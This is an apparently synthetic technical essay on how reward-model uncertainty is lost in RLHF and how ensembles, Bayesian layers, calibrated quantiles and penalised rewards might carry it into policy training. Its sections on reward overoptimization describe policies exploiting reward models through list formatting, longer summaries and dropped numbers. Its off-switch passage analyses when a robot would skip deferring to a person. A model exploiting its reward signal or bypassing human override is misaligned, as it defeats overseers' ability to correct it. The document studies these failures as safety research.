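# Carrying reward-model uncertainty into policy training and action choice

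## How reward uncertainty is lost between the reward model and the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour but people can tell better from worse, as with the tone of an answer or the quality of a summary. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores how good a response or outcome is. They then train the system's policy to produce outputs with high scores. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action, or each possible response in a language model, its probability.

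Many reward functions fit any finite set of human comparisons about equally well but give different scores to responses that nobody compared. Reward uncertainty is doubt about which of these functions is right, and more human judgments could reduce it. It would be useful for a policy to behave differently where this uncertainty is large, for example by taking a safer option or asking a question, but standard training gives it no way to do so. The reward model discards the uncertainty by outputting a single number. Even if it kept the uncertainty, the training objective would then average it out.

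### The standard pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model until it can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this approach, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation. Developers of leading models now run many rounds of this process, mixed with training on tasks whose answers a program can check, but they still use comparisons to capture preferences that are hard to quantify.

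The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(a judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and response together. When two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons to find the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable.

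The 73 percent is how often judges would choose y₁ if the two scores were exactly right. It doesn't measure the reward model's confidence in those scores, because a model can output the same gap after ten comparisons or ten million. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) observes that scalar reward models of this kind provide no measure of uncertainty, so uncertainty is first lost in the reward model's output.

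The policy stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

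The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The formula is still the quickest way to see what the policy is heading for. Between any two responses Z(x) cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is the reference ratio multiplied by exp(gap in reward/β). The formula has one place for the reward, and a number goes there.

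### Doubt about the reward, chance in the outcome, and overoptimization

Reward uncertainty differs from randomness in outcomes. A delivery robot on an icy road may slip, and asking the customer questions doesn't change the odds. The robot may also not know whether the customer would rather have the parcel fast or undamaged, but one question might settle that. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier work on cautious reinforcement learning mostly took the reward as known and focused on random outcomes such as slipping. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text, so when a language model writes a single response, the random quantity that matters is the reward, as Hahami and colleagues note.

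Ignoring reward uncertainty can lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized against the proxies. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in that score fitted d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The gain therefore peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at d = a/b.

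In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, a larger KL penalty acted like stopping the run early. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the formula above, because β applies equally to every response, whether the reward model's score for it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or on none.

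More comparisons push the peak up, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the true gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the data-limited ceiling by only about 40 percent. In their experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best true score followed the square root of log M closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though a plain logarithm did nearly as well there at 0.990. Either curve is flat enough that some reward uncertainty will remain whenever policy training starts.

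### Why only the average survives

Suppose developers repair the first loss. They keep a whole probability distribution over reward functions, with p(r) the probability of function r given the comparisons so far. Averaging r(x, y) over that distribution gives the posterior mean reward, r̄(x, y). If r is the true function, a policy's value on a prompt is

J(π, r) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

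The reward appears once, multiplied by a probability that does not depend on it, and the KL term does not contain it. Averaging over all the candidate functions gives

Σ_r p(r) · J(π, r) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [Σ_r p(r) · r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = J(π, r̄).

An agent that maximises expected value ranks policies exactly as it would if the mean reward r̄ were known to be the true reward. Its best policy is π_ref · exp(r̄/β), normalised. Two reward distributions with the same mean therefore lead to the same behaviour, even if one is much wider than the other. In tasks with many steps, the same result holds for whole sequences of states and actions, as long as the probability of each sequence under a given policy does not depend on which reward function is true.

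Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, call this result well known and state its most important condition, that the agent cannot learn more about its reward. The result also matches common practice. Javed and colleagues remark that methods that infer a distribution over reward functions have usually then optimised the policy for the distribution's mean or for its most probable reward function.

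An expected-value maximiser needs only the mean reward, but optimising a reward model can still go wrong, partly because fitted reward models do not give the posterior mean. Aouad and colleagues show, in the course of a proof, that when the proxy score is the posterior mean, any policy that sees only the comparisons and the prompt has an expected true reward equal to its expected proxy reward, however hard it optimises. Gao and colleagues measured a gap between the two, so their fitted reward models cannot have been posterior means. Fitting picks the one function that best explains the recorded judgments, and nothing in the loss pulls the score of an unfamiliar response back towards the average. Simple noise would not explain why the true score eventually fell in their experiments. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward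 and the noise were normally distributed, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

Improving the reward estimate is different from using its uncertainty in training. Averaging several reward models may reduce overoptimization merely by bringing the score nearer to r̄, and training a policy on that average still makes no use of the spread.

### A running example

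Several reward models trained on the same task form a reward ensemble, and their disagreement is an estimate of reward uncertainty. For example, five equally credible reward models might score two possible responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.02 |

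The variances are population variances, which divide by five. The example also assumes that the five models share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so it does not guarantee this, and the scores of real models have to be aligned first. Gao and colleagues, for instance, shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

Training on the mean favours A. If the reference policy gives A and B probability 0.5 each, the optimal policy chooses A 73 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1. Changing all five of A's scores to 3 leaves these percentages the same. A policy trained on the mean therefore treats a response that one of five credible models scores below zero just like a response with the same mean on which all five agree.

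Four of the five models prefer A by about 2 points each, so an agent that faces many such choices and can tolerate an occasional bad result should choose A. But if the fifth model is right, A earns −1, while B would have earned 1.8. Someone who cannot tolerate that result, or who could have asked a question before answering, has reason to give the fifth score more weight than an average would.

### Where the argument stops applying

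A policy is uncertainty-sensitive if its behaviour changes when reward uncertainty changes but the mean reward stays the same. The derivation above shows which assumptions must be dropped to get such a policy.

The objective can be made nonlinear in the reward. Javed and colleagues optimise a blend of the expected return and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over a stated fraction of the candidate reward functions, those giving the lowest returns. Over the worst fifth, A averages −1 and B averages 1.8, so putting enough weight on CVaR switches the choice from A to B. Subtracting a measure of disagreement from the mean score has a similar effect.

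The agent can also be given an action that gains information, such as asking the user a question. Its later choice can then depend on the answer, which depends on which reward function is true, so the step in the derivation that treats the probabilities as independent of r no longer holds. In the example, learning that the fifth model is right would switch the agent's choice from A to B, and the possibility of that switch gives the question some expected value.

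A policy can also take its current belief as an input. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant whose rules for acting and for asking questions both receive the current belief about the user's goal. The assistant values a question by how the answer would change that belief and the reward it could then expect. A belief input does not by itself make a policy cautious. If the objective is linear and there is nothing left to learn, the policy would still act on the mean of the belief it receives, although that mean can change after training.

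### Deference to a person

Uncertainty about reward can also give an agent a reason to let people overrule it. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act at once and produce U, switch itself off and produce 0, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. A rational person presses it exactly when U is negative, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot believes U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is response A from the example, with the five scores as the possible values of U. Acting at once is worth 3 on average, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If the robot were certain that U is 3, waiting would gain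 nothing. The incentive also depends on the person's choice carrying information about U, so the robot would have no reason to wait for someone who pressed the switch at random.

The robot's incentive to wait for a person's decision can vanish if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/t)), where U is the action's utility to that person. Errors are most likely when little is at stake, and they become more frequent as t increases. At t = 1, waiting on response A is worth about 3.09, which is still better than acting without asking. At t = 2, waiting is worth only about 2.74, and the robot does better to act without asking. They give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

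*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the setting more like actual preference learning. The human sends the robot a set of comparisons, some of them wrong. The robot uses them to infer a distribution over the human's utility function, then acts, does nothing or defers. If the human is imperfectly rational, deferring is never optimal for a robot without uncertainty. For an uncertain robot, deferring is optimal only when its expected value is at least as high as that of acting or doing nothing. If sending messages carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

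Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept some approximation of the full distribution deferred in some cases, and the choice of approximation made little difference. The robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. The theorem already implied this result, so the simulation illustrates it more than it provides independent evidence. The standard pipeline's reward model also provides a single best estimate. The simulated robots had a further advantage over a policy trained in that pipeline, because they still had their estimate of the human's utility when they chose an action.

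## Estimating uncertainty that a policy can use

To account for reward uncertainty during training, developers have to estimate it for every response the policy samples, so each estimate has to take little compute. The estimates also have to stay reliable on responses unlike those that people compared, because optimisation pushes the policy towards such responses. The available methods differ mainly in which parts of the reward model they allow to vary.

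### Full and partial ensembles

The most direct method is a reward ensemble, which uses the mean of its members' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The members usually start from the same pretrained language model and differ in the random seed for fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the seed for pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. Doing the same with a current language model would multiply the cost of pretraining, its most expensive stage.

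Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, tests an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads on one frozen language model. The language model runs once per response and outputs an embedding, a vector that represents the prompt and response together, which each head turns into a score. If the embedding does not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, none of the 20 heads will detect the difference. The researchers also trained ensembles of eight low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in the language model's layers. Each adapter produces its own embedding, so the scores can differ more, but the language model has to run eight times per response. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, uses one trained model and blanks out random parts of the embedding 20 times to get a spread of scores.

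### Estimates from a single model

A Bayesian last layer keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the final scoring layer. If z is the embedding of a response and θ the average weights, the reward is θ·z and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = cI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and c sets the strength of the prior. Each comparison adds information along the direction in which its two embeddings differ, so uncertainty grows as a response's embedding moves in directions that few comparisons covered. This only helps if the language model gives unfamiliar responses embeddings unlike those of the training responses.

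A distributional head outputs a distribution of rewards for each response. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a network to output its mean and standard deviation. They fit both to ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over rewards drawn from the two responses' distributions. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their single network was about as accurate as an ensemble of five (96.1 against 95.5 percent on chat, 76.8 against 78.5 percent on safety).

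Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses, rather than by the standard deviation itself. This measure was 48 to 110 percent higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. It also rose when they reversed some of the training labels, peaked when about half were wrong, and fell again as the reversed labels became consistent. So it responds to both missing data and conflicting labels, and collecting more judgments may not resolve the conflict.

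A less obvious weakness of the overlap measure is that it rates a response scoring far above all the others as less uncertain than a middling one with the same standard deviation. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if the means are 4 apart. A response that exploits the reward model is likely to score far above the others. Sun and colleagues compare each response with up to 10,000 earlier samples from the training run, which should reduce the problem because the scores of those samples also rise during training.

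### Quantile heads and conformal calibration

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its method, UARM, trains a head to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating a response would get, and uses the median as the reward. It then applies conformal calibration, which adjusts intervals on held-out data until they cover a chosen share of outcomes.

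For example, 21 quantiles divide the possible ratings into 20 bins, each of which should hold 5 percent of the probability. For each held-out response, UARM finds the narrowest run of m neighbouring bins for every m, and records the smallest m whose run contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a coverage target of 90 percent, it sorts the recorded values from lowest to highest and takes the 900th. If the quantiles were accurate, that value would be about 18, and a higher value means that the head was overconfident. The interval for a new response is its narrowest run of that many bins. UARM uses the interval's width as its measure of uncertainty, and gives responses with wide intervals less weight in policy updates.

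Pan and colleagues prove that these intervals contain the rating at least 90 percent of the time on average if the held-out and new responses are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Policy training breaks that condition by changing which responses appear, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts may make the intervals unreliable. Coverage for each individual response needs stronger assumptions: the learned quantiles must approach the true ones, the rating distribution must have a single peak, and the calibration set must be very large. Because the intervals cover ratings, they are also wide wherever raters differ, even if more data would not narrow them.

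UARM and an ordinary ensemble each predicted ratings for the half of the test set it was most confident about. On the HelpSteer dataset, UARM explained 54 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings and the ensemble explained 40 percent, compared with 36 percent for a model tested on a random half. The methods differed in their predictions as well as in how their half was chosen, so these figures depend on both the accuracy of the reward predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

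| Method | Cost per scored response | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | One run of a full model per member | Errors from the shared pretrained model |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | The same, after pretraining every member | Errors from the shared text corpus, design and comparisons |
| Heads on a frozen model | One run, plus the small heads | Anything absent from the embedding |
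| Low-rank adapters | One run per adapter | Errors from the shared pretrained weights |
| Bayesian last layer | One run, plus about d² multiplications for an embedding of length d | Errors in the embedding |
| Distributional head | One run, plus the overlap calculation | The difference between missing data and conflicting labels |
| Quantile head with conformal calibration | One run | Changes in the responses after calibration |

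### Scores need a common zero

Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so each ensemble member can have its own zero point for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum or median across members meaningless. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove that shifting all of a model's scores for a prompt by a constant changes neither its accuracy on pairs nor any ranking of responses to that prompt. The usual accuracy tests therefore cannot detect such a shift.

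The running example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose all five models score a third response, C, at 0. Now subtract 1 from every score from Models 1 to 4, and add 4 to every score from Model 5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance | Variance before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 2 | 3.62 | 0.02 |
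| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every model ranks the three responses as it did before, and the means are the same. But A's score now appears perfectly certain and B's appears uncertain, so penalizing variance would lower the score of the wrong response.

A policy trained on the mean does not have this problem, because a constant added to every response to a prompt cancels in the formula for the optimal policy. The variance is different. If r is a model's original score and c its constant, then

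Var(r + c) = Var(r) + Var(c) + 2Cov(r, c),

and the covariance differs from one response to another.

The variance of the gap between A and B is 3.62 both before and after the shift, because the constant added to each model's scores cancels in the gap. The remedy is to subtract each model's score for a common reference response before computing the spread. Subtracting the scores for C restores the original variances. The variances depend on the reference, though. With B as the reference, A has a variance of 3.62 and B has zero, and using A as the reference swaps these values. A typical response from the reference policy, or the average of several, is a sensible choice. The variance then measures uncertainty about how much better a response is than what the reference policy would have written.

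A Bayesian last layer has a similar problem. H contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons provide no information about a feature that depends only on the prompt. That feature still adds to u for every response. Subtracting the reference response's embedding from z removes this contribution.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² during training, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term for its ensembles and warns that unconstrained offsets can inflate the standard deviation. The term removes the need to score reference responses, but it acts only on the training pairs, so the zero points may not match on new prompts.

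Real reward models' scores can depend heavily on the prompt even when human ratings do not. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34 to 64 percent of the variation in six models' scores lay between prompts, compared with almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. This result does not measure how much the members of one ensemble differ.

Centring also removes information that other uses of the scores may need. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30 percent of responses across many HelpSteer prompts. Subtracting the average score of reference responses lowered the selected set's mean human rating for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The size of the drop varied with the model that wrote the references. Some prompts had better responses than others, and centring hides this difference.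 Developers can keep the raw scores for filtering data and use centred ones to measure disagreement within a prompt.

### Calibration and the RewardUQ comparison

Preference probabilities are calibrated if, among all the comparisons where a response is given a 73 percent chance of being preferred, it is preferred about 73 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. *RewardUQ* extends calibration to uncertainty by putting an interval of r ± k·u around each score r, where u is the estimated uncertainty and k is a chosen multiplier. It uses these intervals to calculate the highest and lowest plausible probability that one response beats another. A second calibration error measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside these bounds.

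Very wide intervals would do perfectly on that second measure and be useless. *RewardUQ* therefore calls a prediction confident only if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and ranks methods by

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where w is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all comparisons that are confident and correct, or confident and wrong. A model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, with 40 confident correct answers and 4 confident wrong ones, scores about 0.37.

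The researchers tested scoring heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. They trained each method on three preference datasets, which had about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated the results on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 language models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Skywork reward models (0.6 to 8 billion) already fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons. To limit computation, they tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

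No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the scoring heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that rely on a frozen embedding did well on Skywork models, but on general Qwen3 models they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change more of the network. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration error mostly stayed below 0.10. The error of the bounds mostly stayed below 0.04 but jumped for scoring heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

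These results support starting from a model already trained to judge responses. They are less useful for choosing a method, because the ranking of methods changed with the dataset and starting model. The size of u also can't be compared across methods, because the researchers set k to 2 for scoring heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. They trained no policies, so the comparison doesn't show how the estimates behave under optimisation.

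Small ensembles give noisy estimates of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from K members at √(2/(K − 1)) if scores are normally distributed. That is 71 percent for five members and 32 percent for 20. A minority of models that disagree with the rest can be even harder to detect. If one in five credible reward models scores A below zero, as in the running example, a random ensemble of five will include none of them 33 percent of the time.

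The training labels affect calibration too. A response that 51 percent of judges prefer and one that 99 percent prefer can get the same label, "chosen". Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the judges' confidence where available. They suggest training on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) compared reward models that were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining seeds chose a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed were more likely to overrate each other's choices, which suggests that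 an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will show too little disagreement.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. To compare them, the largest models picked the best of many sampled summaries, and a separate, larger reward model scored each pick against the starting policy's summary. The pick scored higher 90 percent of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3 percent with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3 percent for an average single model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the other models' errors.

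Several errors remained even with the better ensembles. About 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning the share rose to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source. Training for factual consistency instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, to regions where all the ensemble members extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

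*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It treats reward models as independent draws from a training process, with r̄ as the average over all the models the process could produce. As the ensemble grows, the policy that is optimal for its mean score earns a true reward closer to that of the policy that is optimal for r̄. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. If r̄ equals the true reward r*, the ensemble's policy approaches the best achievable one. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the optimum for the biased reward.

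The theorem requires bounded rewards, and its guarantee can be weak when the KL penalty β is small. The constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β times the spread of the true reward, where R is the largest absolute reward. With R = 4 and β = 1, that factor is nearly 3,000.

A similar argument applies to the spread of the scores. The average squared error of a member is Var(r) + (r̄ − r*)², and the ensemble's variance estimates only the first term. Suppose B in the running example is a list, and all five models overrate lists by 1.5 points. Without this error, B's mean would be 0.5, but its variance would still be 0.02. A penalty on variance would favour B because its low variance makes it look safe.

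Building an ensemble from different pretrained models can expose some biases that its members would otherwise share. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score possible answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than Llama-based models did, and words about achievement and freedom lower. The difference appeared even between two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, and it persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own models with identical data and settings. An ensemble built only on Llama would show little variance on such questions. Adding Gemma-based members would make the bias measurable as disagreement, but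 would not reveal errors that come from the preference data.

### Checks before applying a penalty

The offset problem is the easiest to test for. Developers can add a separate random constant to each model's scores for each prompt and recompute the uncertainty. If the uncertainty changes, the scores still need a common reference. Recomputing the uncertainty with different ensemble members or a different training seed shows how much of the estimate is sampling noise.

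A harder test is whether the uncertainty estimate predicts the reward model's errors on the responses that a penalty would affect. This requires new human judgments of policy outputs from several stages of training, because held-out comparisons resemble the reward model's training data. Among responses to the same prompt, those with higher uncertainty should have larger errors. An estimate that only separates hard prompts from easy ones would subtract the same amount from every response to a prompt and leave the policy's choice unchanged. Tuning the size of the penalty can correct an estimate with the wrong scale, but not one that ranks responses incorrectly.

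To detect errors that the reward models share, developers need pairs of responses that isolate a suspected exploit, such as the same answer with and without list formatting, or a summary with and without its numbers. If people are indifferent between the two versions but every reward model prefers the same one by a similar margin, a penalty on disagreement will not correct the error, and developers will need new comparisons that target it.

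## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Once an uncertainty estimate passes these checks, the easiest way to use it is to lower the scores of responses on which the reward models disagree. Each model in the ensemble scores the policy's response, and a fixed rule combines the scores into one number, the penalised reward. Policy training uses this number in place of a single reward model's output, so the training loop barely changes.

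Let μ be the mean of the members' scores for a response and σ their standard deviation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) call the rule μ − λσ², with variance weight λ, uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO). Despite its name, the rule subtracts from the reward and does not reweight training samples. A lower confidence bound, μ − kσ, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score that any member gives. A lower quantile takes the value below which a stated fraction of the possible rewards lie. In the running example, each of these rules can reverse the choice between A and B.

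| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | When B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | Never |
| Mean − λ·variance, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.99 | λ above about 0.25 |
| Mean − k·standard deviation, k = 1 | 1 | 1.86 | k above about 0.54 |
| Minimum | −1 | 1.8 | Always |
| 10 percent quantile | −1 | 1.8 | Quantiles up to 20 percent |

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies μ and σ by 10 but σ² by 100, so λ must be divided by 10 to keep the same preferences. A λ that works for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another. The multiplier k does not need this adjustment because μ and σ scale together.

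Reading k as a confidence level requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If beliefs about a reward are normally distributed, there is about a 2 percent chance that the true reward is below the bound at k = 2. For response A, that bound is −1, and the chance of a reward that low is 20 percent, the highest possible for any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. In any ensemble of five, the lowest score is at most two standard deviations below the mean, so a k above 2 puts the bound for every disputed response below its lowest score.

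A quantile doesn't measure how low the rewards below it are. At the 25 percent quantile, A scores 4 and B scores 1.9, and A would still score 4 if the fifth model had given it −100. CVaR averages all the rewards in the worst fraction, so the −100 would lower A's score.

All of these rules except the plain mean compare members' scores directly, so the scores need a common zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over several models in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on comparisons and treats the policy's log-probabilities as an implicit reward. It first subtracts a baseline for the same prompt from each model's score.

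### When a lower score leads to a better choice

The usual argument for a lower confidence bound concerns where the errors fall. Suppose the true reward r\* of every response lies within k·u of its estimate, where u is that response's uncertainty. Let y\* be the best response. An agent that picks the highest estimate, ŷ, can lose as much as

r\*(y\*) − r\*(ŷ) ≤ k·u(y\*) + k·u(ŷ).

An agent that picks the response with the highest lower bound loses at most 2k·u(y\*), because its choice has a lower bound at least as high as that of y\*. Suppose the error margin k·u is 0.2 for the best response and 5 for a strange response that scores well. The agent's loss is then at most 0.4, compared with a limit of 5.2 if it picks the strange response for its high score without the penalty. With the penalty, the guarantee depends only on the reward model's uncertainty about the best response, which developers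 can partly control, and not on its uncertainty about whatever response the optimiser finds.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to best-of-n sampling. It sets the lower bound from a chosen significance level and proves a high-probability limit on how far the selected response falls short of the best one. The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes reliable only as the number of comparisons grows. The simpler argument above also fails if the true reward lies outside the margin, which happens when all the ensemble members share an error.

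Even an agent that cares only about expected reward may gain from a penalty, if its scores are not posterior means. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed around zero with variance τ², and a fitted score r equals the true reward plus independent normal error with variance u². The posterior mean is then

r · τ²/(τ² + u²) ≈ r − (r/τ²) · u² when u is small.

Correcting the reward estimate for a high-scoring response looks just like subtracting a multiple of the variance. After that correction, developers have no reason to subtract more if they only want to maximize expected reward. A further penalty needs a different justification, such as bad outcomes mattering more than good ones of the same size.

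### One formula for the mean, the minimum and UWO

Hahami and colleagues derive these rules from a contest with an adversary. Let p be the developers' belief about the reward of one response. The adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic belief Q, but pays a price of β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The penalised reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

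To solve this, define Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/Z. This Q\* is the original belief with more weight on low rewards. Taking logarithms gives r = β log p − β log Q\* − β log Z. Substituting that into the total leaves

β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log Z.

The KL term cannot be negative and is zero when Q = Q\*, so

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For response A with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the fifth model from 20 to 97 percent, which lowers the expected reward from 3 to −0.87. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.45 for this change gives a penalised reward of about 0.58.

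When β is large, changing the belief carries a large penalty, so Q stays close to p. Expanding the exponential then gives r̃ ≈ μ − σ²/(2β), which approaches the mean as β grows. When β is small, the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the lowest score. For an ensemble of K equally credible models, r̃ always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β log K, so it approaches the minimum as β shrinks. If p is normal, E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

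| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, exact | A, Gaussian | B, exact | B, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.60 | −5.00 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −197 | 1.82 | 1.00 |

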